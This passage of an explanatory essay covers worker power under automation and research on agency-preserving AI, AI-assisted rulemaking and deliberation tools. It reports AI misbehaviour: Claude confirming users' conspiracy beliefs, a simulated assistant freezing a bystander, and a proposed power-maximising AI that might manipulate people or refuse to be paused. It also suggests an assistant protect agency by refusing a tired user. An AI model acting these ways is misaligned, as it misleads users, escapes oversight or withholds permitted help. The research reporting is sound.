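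Germany gives employees a say in companies they do not own. In many firms with more than 500 workers, employees elect a third of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. The rule also covered smaller joint-stock companies until August 1994, when parliament dropped it for new ones but kept it for most existing ones.

Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining (2021), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, used this change to compare companies founded shortly before and after the cut-off. They found that worker seats did not raise wages. Companies required to have them outsourced less work, but invested more in buildings and machinery, used more capital per worker and paid a larger share of their income to capital. The worker representatives, who could always be outvoted, apparently did not use their seats to resist machines. The study gives little support to the hope that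 a minority of seats would stop owners from taking most of the gains from AI, though workers may value a say for other reasons.

German workers who already had jobs fared well when robots arrived. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) followed workers and regions between 1994 and 2014. Robots did not reduce total employment in the affected regions, because new jobs in business services made up for lost factory jobs. Robots also did not make factory workers more likely to lose their jobs, and many moved to a different occupation with the same employer. Factory employment fell because companies hired fewer young people. Workers' share of income also fell in the regions with more robots.

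The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2020) found that robots reduced employment and wages in the American areas most exposed to them. Dauth and his colleagues found a different result in Germany. Germany's unions, and the works councils that employees elect to represent them inside a company, may explain part of the difference. But Germany also has more vocational training and a large robot-making industry, and Dauth and his colleagues did not set out to separate these causes.

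In Germany and the Pacific ports, people who already had jobs kept them or received compensation, while the next generation found fewer openings. Unions and employers can easily agree to this because the people who lose out are not yet members. Such agreements protect individuals better than they protect workers' influence, which shrinks as members retire and nobody replaces them.

### A rule that a person must decide

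The European Union's data protection law, in force since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based only on automated processing if it seriously affects them, with some exceptions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this right to Uber, which had closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court held that it had not shown this review to be more than symbolic. That December the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. After these rulings, a company cannot satisfy the law just by having an employee approve the software's result.

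Such rulings are possible only where somebody complains, and most people never learn how an official or a manager used a computer's recommendation. Polish job centres are a rare case in which someone counted how often officials overruled the computer. From 2014, the centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could receive. Clerks could change the category, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they did so in 0.58 percent of cases. Clerks often had too little time to question the software and worried about having to justify a change to their superiors, though the software might also have been right nearly every time. Poland abandoned the system in 2019 after its constitutional court ruled against part of it.

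Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people mostly cannot do the required checking, and that requiring it can make faulty software look acceptable and shift the blame to the person overseeing it.

Some people do overrule software. Since 2011, Kentucky has required judges to consider a computed risk score when they decide whether a defendant may await trial at home. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson (2018) found that the scores led to only a small rise in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. Judges have professional standing, and nobody can easily dismiss them for disagreeing with a program. A rule that a human must decide seems to mean more when that person has enough time and can reject a recommendation without being punished, and unions can bargain for both conditions.

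### When a strike no longer stops the work

The main objection to organising is that strikes work only while employers need the strikers, so this remedy gets weaker as AI improves. Mike Schur, who was on the Hollywood writers' negotiating committee in 2023, feared that before 2026 the studios might say "we don't need you", according to *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023). The studios still needed writers in 2026 and signed another contract, but his fear may yet come true.

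British newspaper printers, who had resisted computer typesetting for years, show how a union can lose this power. In January 1986 Rupert Murdoch's company moved its national newspapers to a new plant at Wapping in east London, where computers did much of the printers' work and electricians ran the presses. About 5,500 printers went on strike and the company dismissed them. The newspapers kept appearing, and the unions gave up after about a year. Both the new technology and recent laws against mass and secondary picketing helped the company win.

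The invented example of the bookkeeping company, whose owner replaced 180 of her 200 employees with AI, shows that this weakening need not be steady. Before AI, a strike that stopped all work would have cost her 250,000 in sales a week, or 1,250 per striker. Sales are lower afterwards, but if the AI can't work without the 20 remaining employees, a strike by them could still cost her about 154,000 a week, or 7,700 per striker. If the AI could do 90 percent of the work alone, the strike would cost about 15,000 a week.

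The few people who still control an essential step can therefore become more powerful, as the Pacific dockworkers did, until machines can do that step too. The dockworkers' union kept the ability to stop the ports by insisting that its members repair the new machines, whereas the 180 former bookkeepers cannot strike because their jobs are gone.

### Rights won early

Defenders of institutional remedies reply that workers should use their leverage while they have it to win gains that will outlast it, such as shares, legal rights and board seats. The Pacific pay guarantee has lasted more than fifty years, but dockworkers could close the ports throughout that time, so it does not show that a right can survive without leverage.

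In 1984, after a long union campaign, Sweden's government began taxing company profits to buy shares for funds in which union representatives held many of the board seats. The funds never owned more than a few percent of the stock market. The centre-right parties won the 1991 election and abolished them, and most of the money went to pensions and research. The unions lost the funds even though they were among the strongest in the world and their members' work was as necessary as ever.

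Legal rights can shrink in the same way. The German parliament stopped requiring board seats for workers at new small joint-stock companies. In 2025 the British parliament loosened the rule on automated decisions that Britain had inherited from the EU. The rule now allows most such decisions if people can challenge them and ask for a human to step in.

Enforcing these rights usually requires someone with money and a reason to bring a case. A drivers' union supported the case against Uber, and a journalists' union won the one against Politico. If unions shrink because companies need fewer workers, more of these rights will go unenforced unless a regulator or a public fund takes over the cases. But a regulator depends on the state, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the state to lose interest in its citizens.

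Some gains need little enforcement once people have received them. Nobody could cancel the 13,000 dollars already paid to a retired Pacific dockworker, but Alaska's governor could halve a dividend that the state had not yet paid. A fund that gave people shares in their own names, which they could sell freely, would be harder to raid, though some people would sell early and have nothing later.

Alaska's dividend also created voters who defended it. In 1999 the state asked residents whether it could use part of the fund's earnings for public services, and 83 percent said no. The vote was not binding, but politicians left the dividend formula alone for another 17 years. Alaskans could protect the dividend without threatening to strike because politicians feared how they would vote, but that protection ended when the state ran short of money.

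## Experiments with AI designed to keep people in charge

People benefit from votes, strikes and legal rights only if they can judge a situation for themselves and act on their conclusions. Designers of agency-preserving AI try to protect that ability, and since 2023 researchers have run several experiments to test how well these designs work.

If a man asks an AI assistant to help him leave a job he dislikes, an agency-preserving assistant would check with him before sending his resignation letter, because he could not easily take it back. It would teach him to calculate how long his savings would last, instead of only giving him a figure. It would not try to change his mind if he cared more about free time than money, and it would leave the decision to him. These rules can conflict with his wishes. If he is tired and wants the assistant to choose for him, it can protect his agency only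 by refusing.

### A benchmark for human agency

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six behaviours that help keep people in charge. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write thousands of messages from imaginary users, and kept 500 varied ones for each behaviour. OpenAI's o3 then marked each reply out of ten, subtracting points for listed faults.

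In one test, a student asks why a measure of how well her statistical model fits keeps falling as she adds variables. She wants guidance, not a direct explanation. One AI model suggested an experiment she could run and scored ten. Another explained the answer. It lost 7 points for giving the solution, 5 for leaving her nothing to do, 4 for asking no guiding questions and 2 for not helping her apply the idea later. These deductions total 18, so it scored zero.

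| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | States an unusual preference, for example for palindromes, that conflicts with money or another ordinary benefit | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Sends a paragraph containing one false claim | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the AI to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | 39.2% |
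| Encourage learning | Asks for help with a problem without being told the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the AI to become, for instance, a romantic partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Makes a request that lacks crucial information | 24.2% |

No developer did well on everything. Anthropic's models scored highest on deferring decisions, at 59.5 percent, and xAI's lowest, at 17.8 percent. But Anthropic's models scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1 percent, while Meta's reached 56.2 percent. Sturgeon and colleagues note that models score well on four of the behaviours mostly by doing what the user asks, while deferring decisions and maintaining social boundaries require them to push back.

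Newer models were not always better. Twelve of the older models almost never asked clarifying questions, while the newest, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 62 to 81 percent on this measure. On social boundaries, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored about 90 percent, while its Claude 4 models scored only 12 to 24 percent. Developers can therefore build this behaviour with existing methods and lose it in the next version, and users would not easily notice.

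The scores describe single replies to machine-written messages in English, and some are fragile. One Claude model's high score for asking questions dropped after almost any addition to the message, even a word limit. The marking is also open to dispute, because people disagree about what supports agency. Someone who wants an AI companion, for example, may see a refusal as a restriction on their agency. When 468 people rated 900 of the replies, each person's ratings agreed only weakly with the average of the others' (0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), while o3's agreed better with the human average (0.58). Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against treating the scores as a target.

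### Training an assistant to leave choices to the user

Engineers can train an assistant to increase the user's influence. To do this they need a way to measure that influence, and several have used "empowerment", which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It measures how much control someone has over what happens next, whatever their goals are.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied it to programmers whose assistant suggests the next piece of code. For a programmer who has written the text *s* so far, their measure is

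*E*(*s*) = *I*(*A*; *F* | *s*) = *H*(*A* | *s*) − *H*(*A* | *F*, *s*)

Here *A* is what the programmer types next and *F* is the program at some later point. *H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing *F* reduces the uncertainty about *A*.

Suppose the programmer has four equally likely next steps, so the uncertainty about *A* is 2 bits. If each step leads to a different program, anyone who sees the later program can tell which step she took, so no uncertainty remains and *E* is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If all four steps lead to the same program, she can still choose any of them, but no one can tell from the program which one she took, so *E* is 2 − 2 = 0 bits.

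Nobody can calculate this exactly for real programs, so Ellis and colleagues use a shortcut. *E* can never be larger than *H*(*A* | *s*), so a step that is easy to predict carries little influence. The assistant should write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make. A language model estimates the probability *P* of the next *i* tokens, or pieces of text, and the assistant learns to suggest the largest *i* for which

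−log₂ *P*(next *i* tokens | *s*) < *η*

The threshold *η* sets how high the probability *P* must stay for a suggestion to continue. With *η* at 0.32, the value used in the simulations, *P* has to stay above about 80 percent. If the next five tokens have probabilities of 99, 97, 95, 93 and 60 percent, *P* is about 85 percent after four tokens and 51 percent after five, so the suggestion stops after four.

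The shortcut is reliable only for predictable steps, which cannot matter much. An unpredictable step may also be unimportant. For example, the name a programmer gives a variable is hard to guess but usually changes nothing.

Ellis and colleagues trained three small Llama and Qwen models on attempts at 4,138 programming problems. Another model, Gemma 3, wrote the attempts and played the programmer in simulated tests. In these tests, the new method raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192 percent compared with a conventional training method using the same data.

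Eighteen people then tried two assistants for 15 minutes each without knowing which was which. Both used the same Llama model, but one had the new training and the other had only a limit on the length of its suggestions. With *η* now at 4, the trained assistant could continue until *P* fell to about 6 percent. It still made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person against 333) and shorter ones. Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would rather use it. They accepted 8.1 percent of its suggestions, against 6.2 percent of the other's, and deleted less of what they had accepted.

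The result is encouraging for designers because people preferred the assistant that did less. But the group was small, and Ellis and colleagues did not test whether the participants could program better alone afterwards. Their method increases what people can do with the assistant, but a programmer who never writes routine code may forget how to.

### Trials of AI and learning

To find out whether people keep their skills, researchers have to test them after taking the AI away. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues did this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), a trial that also compared two designs of the same AI. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a large Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised with textbooks and notes, and another with GPT Base,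 a chatbot much like the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. A third used GPT Tutor, which drew on material from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton.

Students with GPT Base, an unrestricted chatbot, solved 48 percent more practice problems than the textbook group but scored 17 percent worse on a later test without AI, KQED reports. Students with GPT Tutor, which had safeguards, solved 127 percent more practice problems, and their test scores matched those of the textbook group. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch" and that GPT Tutor's safeguards prevented most of the harm.

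This experiment is the best evidence that design can protect a skill, because the researchers decided who got which version. The evidence is still modest, since students learned no more from the tutor than from their textbooks. A school that looked only at practice results would have thought that both chatbots worked and that the tutor worked extremely well.

A trial with adults found a similar loss. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library that was new to them, by completing two tasks in at most 35 minutes. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution if asked. All of them then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group's average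 was 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter lower, not 17 percent lower as InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, reports. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and found six ways of using the assistant. People who handed it the whole task took about 19.5 minutes and scored 39 percent. People who let it write code and then asked questions until they understood the code took 24 minutes and scored 86 percent. If that difference held generally, understanding the work would take less than a quarter more time. But the 26 people with AI averaged only about four per group, and because they chose their own way of working, those who asked questions may already have been better learners.

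Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran larger trials with a newer model, GPT-5, and 1,222 people recruited online. In the first experiment, participants solved 12 fraction problems with or without AI. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Former AI users solved 57 percent of these and skipped 20 percent, while people who had worked without AI solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent. However, the researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with AI could reach three by copying answers. The AI group may therefore have kept more people who were poor at fractions.

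The second experiment fixed this by testing everybody before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to 71 percent against 77 percent, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Liu and colleagues then asked people how they had used the AI:

| Use of the AI | Share of AI group | Solved without AI | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for direct answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
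| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Comparison group without AI | – | 77% | 7% |

Hints appear harmless and answers harmful, as supporters of tutor-like AI would expect, but this may partly reflect who chose to ask for each. People who had an assistant and ignored it did much better than the comparison group, who never had one, which is hard to explain as an effect of the AI. They were probably better at fractions or more determined, although the three easy problems beforehand had not shown a significant difference. The same may be true of people who asked for hints.

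Liu and colleagues also found lower scores and more giving up in a third experiment, on reading comprehension. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and payment did not depend on correct answers, so participants lost nothing by skipping. People with an exam or a salary at stake might try harder.

These trials cannot show how years of AI use affect a population. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that AI companies' records show which tasks people do with AI but not whether they could do them alone, while experiments test this only for narrow groups. Fan says nobody has shown that AI erodes skill formation across a population, because existing measurements cannot detect such an effect. Fan proposes linking consenting users' records to independent tests of their skills, and varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints, feedback or marks.

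### What happens in real conversations

Outside experiments, people choose what to ask. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

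The conversation study defines people as disempowered in a situation if they have false beliefs about it, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their own values. By this definition, losing a skill does not always count. Somebody who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is no less empowered. The learning trials and the conversation study therefore measure different losses.

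To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a larger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The ratings mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what a user did next. The larger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, since two people choosing among four levels at random would be that close about 63 percent of the time.

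Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of them, Claude confirmed a user's belief that family members or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. Severe potential to distort values or actions was rarer. There were signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations, and had acted in ways they regretted in 0.018 percent. In one group of cases, people sent romantic or family messages that Claude had written and then said the words were not their own. The last two rates are probably underestimates, because few people return to tell a chatbot that they regret its advice.

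The rates varied widely by subject. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development, which made up about 40 percent of use. At 100 million conversations a day, the researchers' assumption for a large chatbot, even a rate of 0.076 percent would mean about 76,000 conversations a day.

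They also examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year. They could not say why, because the models, the users and the kinds of people who leave ratings all changed.

Users rated conversations with disempowering potential more favourably than average. Ratings were also above average where users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average where users had acted on the AI's words and shown regret. People seem to dislike this kind of help only when they notice its effects.

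Companies often use people's ratings of replies to train a preference model, which predicts what replies people will like and is then used to train an assistant. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts meant to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used a preference model to select among them. The selected replies were about as disempowering as the rest, so training an assistant with that model would probably not have eliminated such replies.

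The critics claim that owners' incentives defeat good design, and consumers' incentives may do the same, since consumers can reward a chatbot for agreeing with them. But the programmers in the study by Ellis and colleagues preferred the more restrained assistant. A programmer finds out within minutes that a suggestion was wrong, while someone with a false belief about a partner may never find out. The market may therefore support agency-preserving design in technical work but not in personal life.

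### When every user is well served and people still lose

All these studies measure one person's agency, usually in one conversation. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a population's influence over its economy and state, which can fall even if every measure of individual agency improves.

A hypothetical insurance company has 100 clerks who each settle 100 claims a day, which covers every claim customers send in. If 50 clerks strike, 5,000 claims a day go unsettled. The company then buys an AI assistant that asks clerks for their own view first, explains its reasoning and never manipulates them. Each clerk can now settle 200 claims a day, understands the work better and likes the assistant. But if 50 clerks strike, the other 50 can settle all 10,000 daily claims, and the company loses nothing.

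The assistant would score well on a benchmark and the clerks would do well on a skills test, but the clerks would have lost most of their power to stop the work. The outcome depends on demand, because if cheaper service brought in 20,000 claims a day, a strike by half the clerks would leave 10,000 unsettled, and the clerks would be in a stronger position than before.

The same could happen to a whole country. Each citizen might have a patient and honest assistant, and no conversation would show anything wrong, while the government raised less of its revenue from their wages and the army needed fewer of them as soldiers. Sharma and colleagues suggest another route, in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone. If the people in these teams often let the AI decide, their work could slowly drift from the values that people alone would have expressed.

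An assistant can also help its own user at other people's expense. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. On a five-by-five grid, a user and a bystander walk towards goals that change, and an assistant trained to serve only the user can move boxes. The researchers counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's empowerment was lower with this assistant than with one that acted at random.

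The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27 to 96 percent of the layouts, depending on what it could do and how the researchers had trained it. Both extremes came from an assistant that could move any box and freeze the bystander for three turns. When trained to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it, this assistant disempowered the bystander in 96 percent of layouts, often by freezing them. When trained to maximise the user's empowerment instead, it did so in 27 percent. Yang and colleagues think the rate was lower because the assistant already modelled the bystander as moving at random and so gained less by stopping them. In one layout the bystander started out trapped behind a box, and the assistant left them there because letting them out never helped the user.

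The researchers also tried training an assistant to increase both people's empowerment equally. Among 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander, this improved the bystander's position in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, so a user who could choose would have a reason to pick the ordinary one. The simulated bystanders never fought back or complained, whereas real people would.

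Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI that would increase a long-term total of everybody's power, calculated so that inequality and risk lower the total. A later paper on the same idea, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), lists unwelcome behaviours that could result, such as manipulating people's beliefs, sometimes refusing to let anybody pause the AI, and moving power from some people to others. The paper also leaves out people's ability to influence one another, which is a large part of politics. Somebody would still have to decide how to weigh one person's power against another's, which is the kind of political choice that critics do not want designers to make.

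### Skills that institutions depend on

Defenders of agency-preserving AI reply that institutions depend on the skills and habits that these experiments measure. A law may require a person to approve AI-written code, but it protects nobody if that person cannot find the errors. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, AI users fell furthest behind the others at finding errors. Ben Green likewise found that people mostly cannot do the checking that oversight rules require. Fan adds that societies have recovered from past technological change by forming new skills, so damage to that process would do harm far beyond one classroom.

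Independent judgement can also benefit a group more than it benefits any one member. Suppose a panel of 101 citizens votes on a question with a correct answer. If each member judges independently and is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If they all instead copy an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, each member is right more often, but the panel is right only 80 percent of the time. An assistant that taught members to judge better, raising each from 60 to 65 percent while they still decided separately, would make the majority right about 99.9 percent of the time. Real people share some of their mistakes, so the true gap would be smaller, and many political questions have no correct answer.

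This reply is strongest for elections, juries and professional supervision, where the law gives people a role and the danger is that they will perform it badly. It is weaker for wages and strikes, because the insurance clerks lost their leverage even though they kept all their skills. It also does not show that skilled people will use their skills politically, since none of these experiments followed participants to see whether those with better-designed AI were more likely to vote, join a union or challenge a manager.

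Researchers could test this by giving whole workplaces or towns either a tutor-like assistant or an ordinary one, and comparing union membership, upheld complaints, pay settlements and turnout at local elections. That would take years and need many employers or councils to accept an assistant they hadn't chosen. The comparison would still not show what happens once employers and governments stop needing people, unless that had already happened in some of the places studied.

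## Trials of AI that speeds up government and deliberation

An AI assistant that perfectly preserved people's agency would still leave parliaments and regulators as slow as before. Some engineers and legal scholars therefore want to use AI to speed up these institutions, which would be a technical answer to the argument that institutions are too slow. Critics of technical fixes can question whether slowness is a technical problem, and people who think institutions are too slow can question whether AI would speed them up enough.

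In a hypothetical example, an agency takes 36 months to make a rule limiting how employers use AI to dismiss staff. Drafting and analysis take 18 months, consultation takes 6, and litigation and the political decision take 12. If AI made drafting and analysis ten times faster, they would take 1.8 months and the whole process would take 19.8, making it about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant drafting and analysis would only double the speed, because the other 18 months would remain. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

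Designers have proposed tools for most of the stages:

| Use of AI | What it does | Delay it could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and analysing rules | Searches laws and studies and writes a first draft | The 18 months of drafting and analysis |
| Sorting public comments | Groups thousands of replies by theme | Part of the 6 months of consultation |
| Finding common ground | Writes statements that a divided group can endorse | Consultation and perhaps part of the political decision |
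| AI delegates | Read, argue or vote on a person's behalf | The time citizens need to take part |
| Continuous compliance checks | Compare companies' records with the rule all year | The time between a breach and its discovery, after the rule is in force |

### Governments that draft with AI

The evidence on drafting is the weakest, because it comes mostly from announcements and leaks. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates set up an office to write and revise laws with AI, and officials forecast that it would make lawmaking 70 percent faster.

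In the United States, the Washington Post reported in July 2025 on an AI tool for identifying federal regulations to repeal, built by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk had led. In a presentation, DOGE set a target of eliminating half of about 200,000 regulations and claimed that the tool had helped decide on more than 1,000 sections of housing rules in under two weeks. A housing official told the newspaper that the tool had made several errors, such as wrongly stating that the drafters of a rule had misunderstood the law. Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* (2025) found that DOGE had saved little money and successfully automated very little.

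ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation, which sets car safety standards, planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini model. It wanted drafts ready for White House review within 30 days, and its chief lawyer told staff that rules only had to be "good enough".

Outsiders have struggled to check how the government uses AI in rulemaking. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), the non-profit Democracy Forward sued four federal bodies in October 2025, alleging that they had ignored its requests for records on the subject. Skerry (2026), writing for the consumer group Public Citizen, says the government should not use AI in rulemaking at all.

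Courts may be a bigger obstacle than critics because they can strike down a poorly reasoned decision, as the Supreme Court did in the airbag case. An agency that uses AI must still give its reasons, but a computing specialist told Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, that people generally cannot understand how current AI systems reach their conclusions.

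The time saved can disappear if courts reject hastily drafted rules more often. Suppose that, in the example, every rule that takes officials 36 months survives in court, but only half of those that AI drafts in 19.8 months do, and the agency starts again after each loss. The AI method would then take two attempts on average, or 39.6 months. It is slower overall if more than 45 percent of its rules fail.

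### Checking compliance all the time

American power stations have measured their sulphur dioxide emissions continuously and reported hourly figures since the 1990s. AI could extend such checks to records that are harder to interpret than meter readings. An agency could check weekly whether managers had really reviewed software recommendations before dismissing people. Courts now find this out only if somebody sues, as Uber's drivers did.

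In 2022, French tax officials said AI had found about 20,000 undeclared swimming pools in aerial photographs, worth some 10 million euros in tax. It is easier to verify that a pool exists than that a manager thought about a decision.

Automatic checks also repeat a mistake for everyone it affects. From 2015, the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to demand money back from hundreds of thousands of people who had received benefits. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI, and assumed that people earned their income evenly over the year. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months and claimed benefits while unemployed for the other six therefore seemed to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight. The scheme was unlawful, and the government had to return the money.

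### Sorting what the public says

The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Its AI team built a tool called Consult, which proposes themes for each question and then assigns themes to every response. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the tool on a live Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as injections. Four officials revised the proposed themes, and six then checked Consult's assignments.

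The team used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a tool misses a theme or adds a wrong one. If Consult finds themes A and B where the official finds A, B and C, the score is 0.8. Consult averaged 0.76, and the officials left its themes unchanged for 60 percent of responses. The median check took 23 seconds. At that pace, checking 100,000 answers would take about 640 hours, though the real total would be higher because long answers take more time.

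People also disagree with one another about themes. In an earlier evaluation, the team compared two officials' work and got a score of 0.81. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 on a later consultation about water, compared with 0.74 between human reviewers.

These results are good, but officials in the Scottish trial saw Consult's answer before giving their own, which may have raised the score. They changed 40 percent of responses, however, so they were not simply approving its work, unlike the Polish job-centre clerks, who almost never overruled their software.

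The evaluation also says that Consult ranked themes in almost the same order as the officials did. In the evaluation's example question, Consult ranked theme A first with 318 responses and theme B second with 277. After the officials' corrections, B led by 329 to 250. The top three themes were the same, but a minister who asked for the public's main concern would have received a different answer.

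Consult was worst at identifying unusual opinions. Officials used the label "Other", meant for reasons not on the list, 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where officials added this label, they were replacing Consult's label "No Reason Given", so Consult had recorded people who gave a reason as having given none. Makinson and colleagues suggest keeping more of the themes that Consult first proposes, which might fix much of this problem.

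In May 2025 the UK government promised that officials would always review how Consult sorted responses. The officials in the trial hoped to check only a share of the responses once they trusted the tool more. Having officials sort a random sample without seeing Consult's answers would show whether that trust was justified.

Suppose analysing responses takes two of the six months of consultation, and the other four are for people to read the proposal and reply. If AI also makes the analysis ten times faster, the invented rule takes 18 months, half as long as before.

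### Finding common ground

A more ambitious use of AI is to help people agree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built the Habermas Machine and tested it with 5,734 participants in Britain. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people could reach agreement under ideal conditions.

In a typical round, five people each write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. Another predicts how each person would rank them, and the system uses those predictions to simulate an election. Participants rank the leading statements and write criticisms of the winner, which the system uses to revise it. A round takes about 15 minutes.

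The Habermas Machine's designers now decide how it counts the predicted rankings, which is a political decision because the method can change which statement wins. Suppose three of the five people would rank statement A first, B second and C last, while the other two would rank C first, B second and A last. A would beat each of the other statements by three votes to two, so the Habermas Machine's method would choose it. A method that tried to avoid anybody's last choice would pick B. An earlier version of the system compared several counting methods, including one that considered only the most dissatisfied participant.

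To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six, trained one member of each as a mediator, and offered that person a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statements to the human mediator's 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators were not professionals, so the result does not show that AI is better than an experienced mediator.

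Discussion through the machine also reduced division. The researchers scored a group's agreement as 60 points if 80 percent of its members agreed with a proposal and 20 percent disagreed. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, and the share of groups that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent in one set. Agreement did not change among 372 people who only read one another's opinions. But the researchers found a similar shift in the rounds where participants preferred the human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from mediation itself. The machine's clearest advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds, while a person takes several minutes.

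The machine gave weight to minority views as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29 percent of the divided groups on average, and their views had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements and about 36 percent in the revised ones.

The researchers then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. After discussion, support for making asylum easier rose from 39 to 51 percent, and support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60 to 75 percent. Opinions on Brexit did not change. Participants did not hear the expert evidence that such assemblies usually include, and the result did not affect anyone's taxes or job.

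An earlier trial, *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), aimed only to improve conversation. It gave one person in each divisive online discussion an assistant that suggested how to word messages. Their partners found the conversation better, and both sides became more willing to let opponents speak, but policy views did not change. People who distrust AI that shifts opinions may prefer this more modest aim.

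Critics of the Habermas Machine object to its purpose. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, a 2026 paper that builds on the system, summarises several of them, including one who argues that Habermas never wanted discussion to aim at consensus. Others call such tools solutionist, saying they take politics out of public life and bypass the organisations that connect citizens to the state. Communications of the ACM's *Counterpoint*, an older essay on online democracy, blamed falling participation on a declining democratic culture rather than a lack of technology. It cited the influence of money and vote suppression, which a better summary of opinions would not change.

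*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) discusses whether the method could work for more than five people. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that a statement written to please a very large group may become short and bland, and that it is hard to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions contains invented ones. They suggest a design, still only a proposal, that would divide 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, find common ground at each table, and then combine the tables' statements in clusters of ten. Residents could then inspect 111 statements at three levels instead of one at the end.

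### Delegates that take part for people

Mediators like the Habermas Machine save organisers time, but citizens still have to read, write and come back as the discussion changes. *Habermolt* (2026) cites this burden on citizens as the reason to give each person an AI representative that deliberates for them.

An AI delegate has to know what its user thinks. In 2024 Jairo Gudiño, Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo trained language models to predict Brazilians' choices between policy proposals from the 2022 presidential election. The models were right 69 to 76 percent of the time, and were most accurate for liberal and university-educated people.

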